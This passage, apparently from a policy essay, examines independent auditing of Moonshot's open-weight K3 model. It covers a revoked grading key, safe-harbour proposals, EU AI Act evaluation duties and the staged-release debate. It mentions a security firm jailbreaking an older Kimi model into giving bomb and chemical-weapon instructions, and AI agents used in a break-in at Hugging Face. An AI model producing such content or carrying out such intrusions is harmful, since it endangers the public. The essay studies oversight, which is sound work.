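Third-party hosts have their own terms. Databricks, an American data company that offers Kimi models, forbids customers to use the models' outputs to build anything that competes with Kimi, and it can suspend anyone it reasonably suspects of breaking its rules. Its Kimi terms don't mention jailbreaks, although its general agreement also applies. A researcher could train a safer rival model on K3's answers using a downloaded copy, but not through Databricks.

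### An audit that lost its grader

An auditor with every right to test K3 may still depend on a closed model. Agarwal used OpenAI's models to grade answers and as a comparison, and reports that OpenAI revoked the account key for "prohibitive biological use". On 6 August 2026, Agarwal put questions about hazardous biology to GPT-4o and used an OpenAI model as a judge. Agarwal ran more biology grading on 8 August, and the key stopped working within about an hour and a half of its last successful use.

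Agarwal searched every log made with the old key and found no answers that OpenAI had refused or cut short because of the flag, so the audit was not disrupted. This is only Agarwal's account, and OpenAI's suspicion was understandable, since a thousand questions about pathogens look much the same whether an auditor or an attacker sends them. But if OpenAI had acted two days earlier, it could have interrupted an audit of another company's model.

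Agarwal could have avoided some of this risk. A short program can mark multiple-choice answers, and an auditor who grades the rest with a downloaded open-weight model can't lose access to it. Comparisons with a closed model such as GPT-4o would still depend on access that OpenAI can cut off.

### Protection for good-faith testing

Two years earlier, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) had argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws. They asked US policymakers for a *safe harbour*, which protects researchers who test in good faith and follow agreed rules. Congress already encouraged such protection for people who look for security flaws in ordinary software, but not for AI safety research. A useful safe harbour has to cover account closures as well as lawsuits, because researchers can lose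 access without being sued, as happened when Agarwal lost a key.

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that, as of early 2025, no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside testing and many companies' policies discouraged it. Charnock and colleagues, citing later work by Longpre and others, say outside testing matters because outside reviewers bring different expertise and methods, so they can find problems that a company's own staff miss.

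In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts it promises to refrain from legal action over good-faith research, waive some of its terms of service, and support the researcher if someone else makes a legal claim. HackerOne names Anthropic among its customers but doesn't say that Anthropic, or any other AI developer, has adopted the safe harbour.

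The promise covers only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls, which leaves a gap for audits like Agarwal's. If OpenAI adopted it, Agarwal's tests of GPT-4o would probably qualify. It is less clear whether OpenAI would have to let Agarwal use its models to grade K3's answers, because K3 belongs to Moonshot. Moonshot could adopt the same terms, but its promise wouldn't bind OpenAI.

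American law is also uncertain. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law, but CyberScoop reports that this policy may not cover all AI research. Auditors who run a downloaded model on their own machines face the least risk under the hacking law, since they aren't accessing anyone else's computer.

### What the EU requires

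The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models with *systemic risk*, meaning dangers specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that total is

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where *N* is the number of parameters active for each token and *D* is the number of training tokens. K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so it would reach the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens. Marin's developers used 18 trillion on a smaller model, which suggests that K3 is probably over the line.

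Publishing the weights doesn't remove these duties. According to the European Commission, developers that release models under a free and open-source licence may be exempt from some basic obligations, but those whose models carry systemic risk must still notify the Commission and keep the models safe and secure. K3's licence may not qualify for the exemption, because it sets conditions for large businesses.

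The Act requires these developers to evaluate their models, and most of the detail about outside evaluators is in a Code of Practice. Signing is voluntary, but the European Commission has confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to comply with the law (*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The experts who led the drafting of the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* assumed that its duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

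| | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Qualified outside evaluators as well as the developer's own team | An adequate number of outside evaluators, under selection criteria that the developer publishes |
| What they get | Suitable access, which can include activations, gradients and the version with the fewest safeguards, plus relevant training data and earlier results | Free access to the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards |
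| Time | At least 20 business days for most risks | No stated limit |
| When the developer can skip it | The model is at least about as safe as one already assessed, or an early search found no qualified evaluator | The model is at least about as safe as one already assessed |

Developers that sign also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against outside evaluators who test released models and publish what they find. In return, evaluators must follow rules on matters such as users' data and the disclosure of flaws. The developer can't delay publication for more than 30 business days except in unusual cases, for instance if publishing would substantially increase the danger. This protection is stronger than HackerOne's because a regulator backs it. But the developer decides who qualifies as an evaluator, so a researcher it hasn't selected may not be protected.

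The Code treats public download as one acceptable way to give evaluators access after release, so an open-weight developer meets part of this commitment automatically. The download might not include the version with the fewest safeguards, though an auditor can often make something similar by fine-tuning. Public download also can't replace the tests that should happen before release. If a developer finds a model's risks unacceptable, the Code requires appropriate measures, which can include withdrawing or recalling the model, but a developer can't recall open weights once thousands of people have copied them.

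According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission could use fines to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models from 2 August 2026. Moonshot had published K3's weights six days earlier.

The American government has tested more open-weight models than most governments, but it has less power to require tests. NIST, the standards agency that contains CAISI, can write testing standards but can't make them binding, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. The article estimates that $60 million a year would pay for regular testing, including of Chinese models. It also suggests that test results could justify barring American companies from hosting some of those models. Such a ban wouldn't remove copies already downloaded, but auditors who can't afford their own machines would have fewer places to test the models.

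### What eleven days allowed

Moonshot first released K3 only through its own service, on 16 July 2026, and then let anyone download it on 27 July. This *staged release* gave outsiders eleven days to test the model while Moonshot could still have kept the weights private. Seven of those were business days, about a third of the minimum that the EU's Code considers appropriate for most risks.

UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment within that time, but Moonshot's hosting setup limited which tests they could run. UK AISI planned to wait until K3's weights were public before giving it the same tests as GLM-5.2. Nobody could fine-tune K3 through an ordinary endpoint, so outsiders who relied on Moonshot's service also could not investigate what people could turn the model into after downloading it.

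A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a release brings a benefit *B*, but there is a probability *p* that the model is dangerous enough to cause a loss *L*. Testing first costs *c* in delay and detects a dangerous model with probability *d*, in which case the developer keeps the weights private. If the tests raise no false alarms, testing first is better than releasing immediately by

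$$p\,d\,(L - B) - c.$$

If *p* is 2% and *L* is 100 times *B*, tests that would catch half of all dangerous models justify a delay that loses up to 99% of the release's benefit. Tests that would catch only one in twenty justify losing about 10%. These numbers are invented, but whatever the real ones are, the usefulness of a staged release depends on how well the tests it permits can detect dangerous models. It has no value if the developer would release the model whatever the tests found. Moonshot had announced the date for K3's weights beforehand and kept to it.

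CFG notes that OpenAI, by contrast, delayed the release of gpt-oss in July 2025 for additional safety testing. The delay shows that a developer can postpone a release, though it doesn't prove that a bad result would have stopped this one.

A better first stage for K3 would have lasted at least four weeks and given a few outside groups either fine-tuning access or the weights, under an agreement not to share them. Moonshot could also have said in advance which results would make it postpone releasing the weights for download. Meanwhile, the public could still have used K3 through the hosted service, which was already running.

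An audit after release can still lead a company to add its own filters before it uses the model, lead a host to drop the model, or inform the developer's next release. But even quick testing may not help if the results are delayed. According to a Just Security article by a former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department, CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the findings then sat inside the Commerce Department for months. DeepSeek had no power to stop publication, so it was the American government that kept its own auditors' findings from the people deciding whether to use the model.

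### Whether the scrutiny justifies the release

Companies that support open weights argue in an open letter, published by Microsoft as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), that outside testing makes AI safer. Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 signatories when the letter appeared on 24 July 2026, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by 2 August, including OpenAI. The companies point out that closed models can also fail or fall into the wrong hands, sometimes in ways that outsiders can't detect. They compare open weights to open-source software, where many people can find and fix the same flaw, and argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use.

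The signatories' best evidence came from the break-in at Hugging Face that July. CBS News reports that Hugging Face turned to open-weight models to help investigate because the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude models misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack. The law firm Mishcon de Reya adds that the agents responsible for the break-in ran on OpenAI's closed models, not on open-weight ones. Many signatories have a financial interest in the outcome because they make chips, rent out computers or sell products built on open models, but that doesn't make the example less relevant.

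The comparison with software is weaker for repairs, because outside scrutiny of open weights is better at finding problems than at removing them. CBS News also reports that the security company Mindgard spent a week jailbreaking Kimi K2.6, an older Moonshot model, until it gave instructions for making bombs and chemical weapons. Mindgard alerted Moonshot but had not received a reply. A fix wouldn't reach existing copies anyway, and the letter's signatories acknowledge that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse.

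Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) calls Anthropic the most prominent company that didn't sign. In a reply published by Anthropic on 27 July, Amodei accepts that open-weight models without dangerous abilities are a public good. He is concerned about more capable ones because developers can't easily add safeguards to open weights, monitor their use or withdraw them. His main example is biology. A capable model might help somebody turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even if everything went well. Amodei wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and argues that the results should be used to judge whether openness adds risk.

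A common reply is that restrictions affect only those who obey them. The Next Web points out that Anthropic made a similar argument a month earlier, when it switched off two of its models worldwide because of an American export-control order and objected that other companies' models had the same abilities. The reply is a good argument against a national ban, which Amodei doesn't support either. It also applies to some extent to mandatory testing, because a developer in a country without the requirement could release its model untested. Amodei concedes that the tests would have to be global and thinks China might agree to limited cooperation on biological weapons. Until that happens, the rule would bind American developers but not cover some of the strongest open-weight models.

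A developer can also take a middle position, keeping the weights private but giving auditors white-box access through a host. It could then still correct the model or cut off anyone who misused it. Özcan and colleagues make a compatible proposal, in which a developer opens a model further only as it demonstrates the model is safe. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage the security risks, which include auditors working out details of a model's design from its token probabilities or leaking ways around its filters. They also say the most private forms of access need to become more efficient before developers can rely on them for large models.

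The best objection to hosted access is that somebody has to grant it, which brings back the problems of developer-dependent audits. A neutral host with published admission rules and no power over what auditors publish would reduce these problems. Moonshot doesn't appear to have offered such an arrangement for K3.

For models well behind the frontier, publishing the weights usually adds little danger, and the outside scrutiny it allows is a good reason to do it. The case for publishing is much weaker for a model that might give attackers new abilities. Few groups can thoroughly test a model the size of K3, and most of them could do much of that work through hosted access before the developer decides whether to release the weights. But it is hard to know in advance which groups to admit. Agarwal did the K3 audit alone, for a small organisation, and a developer choosing a few auditors might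 easily have left Agarwal out.
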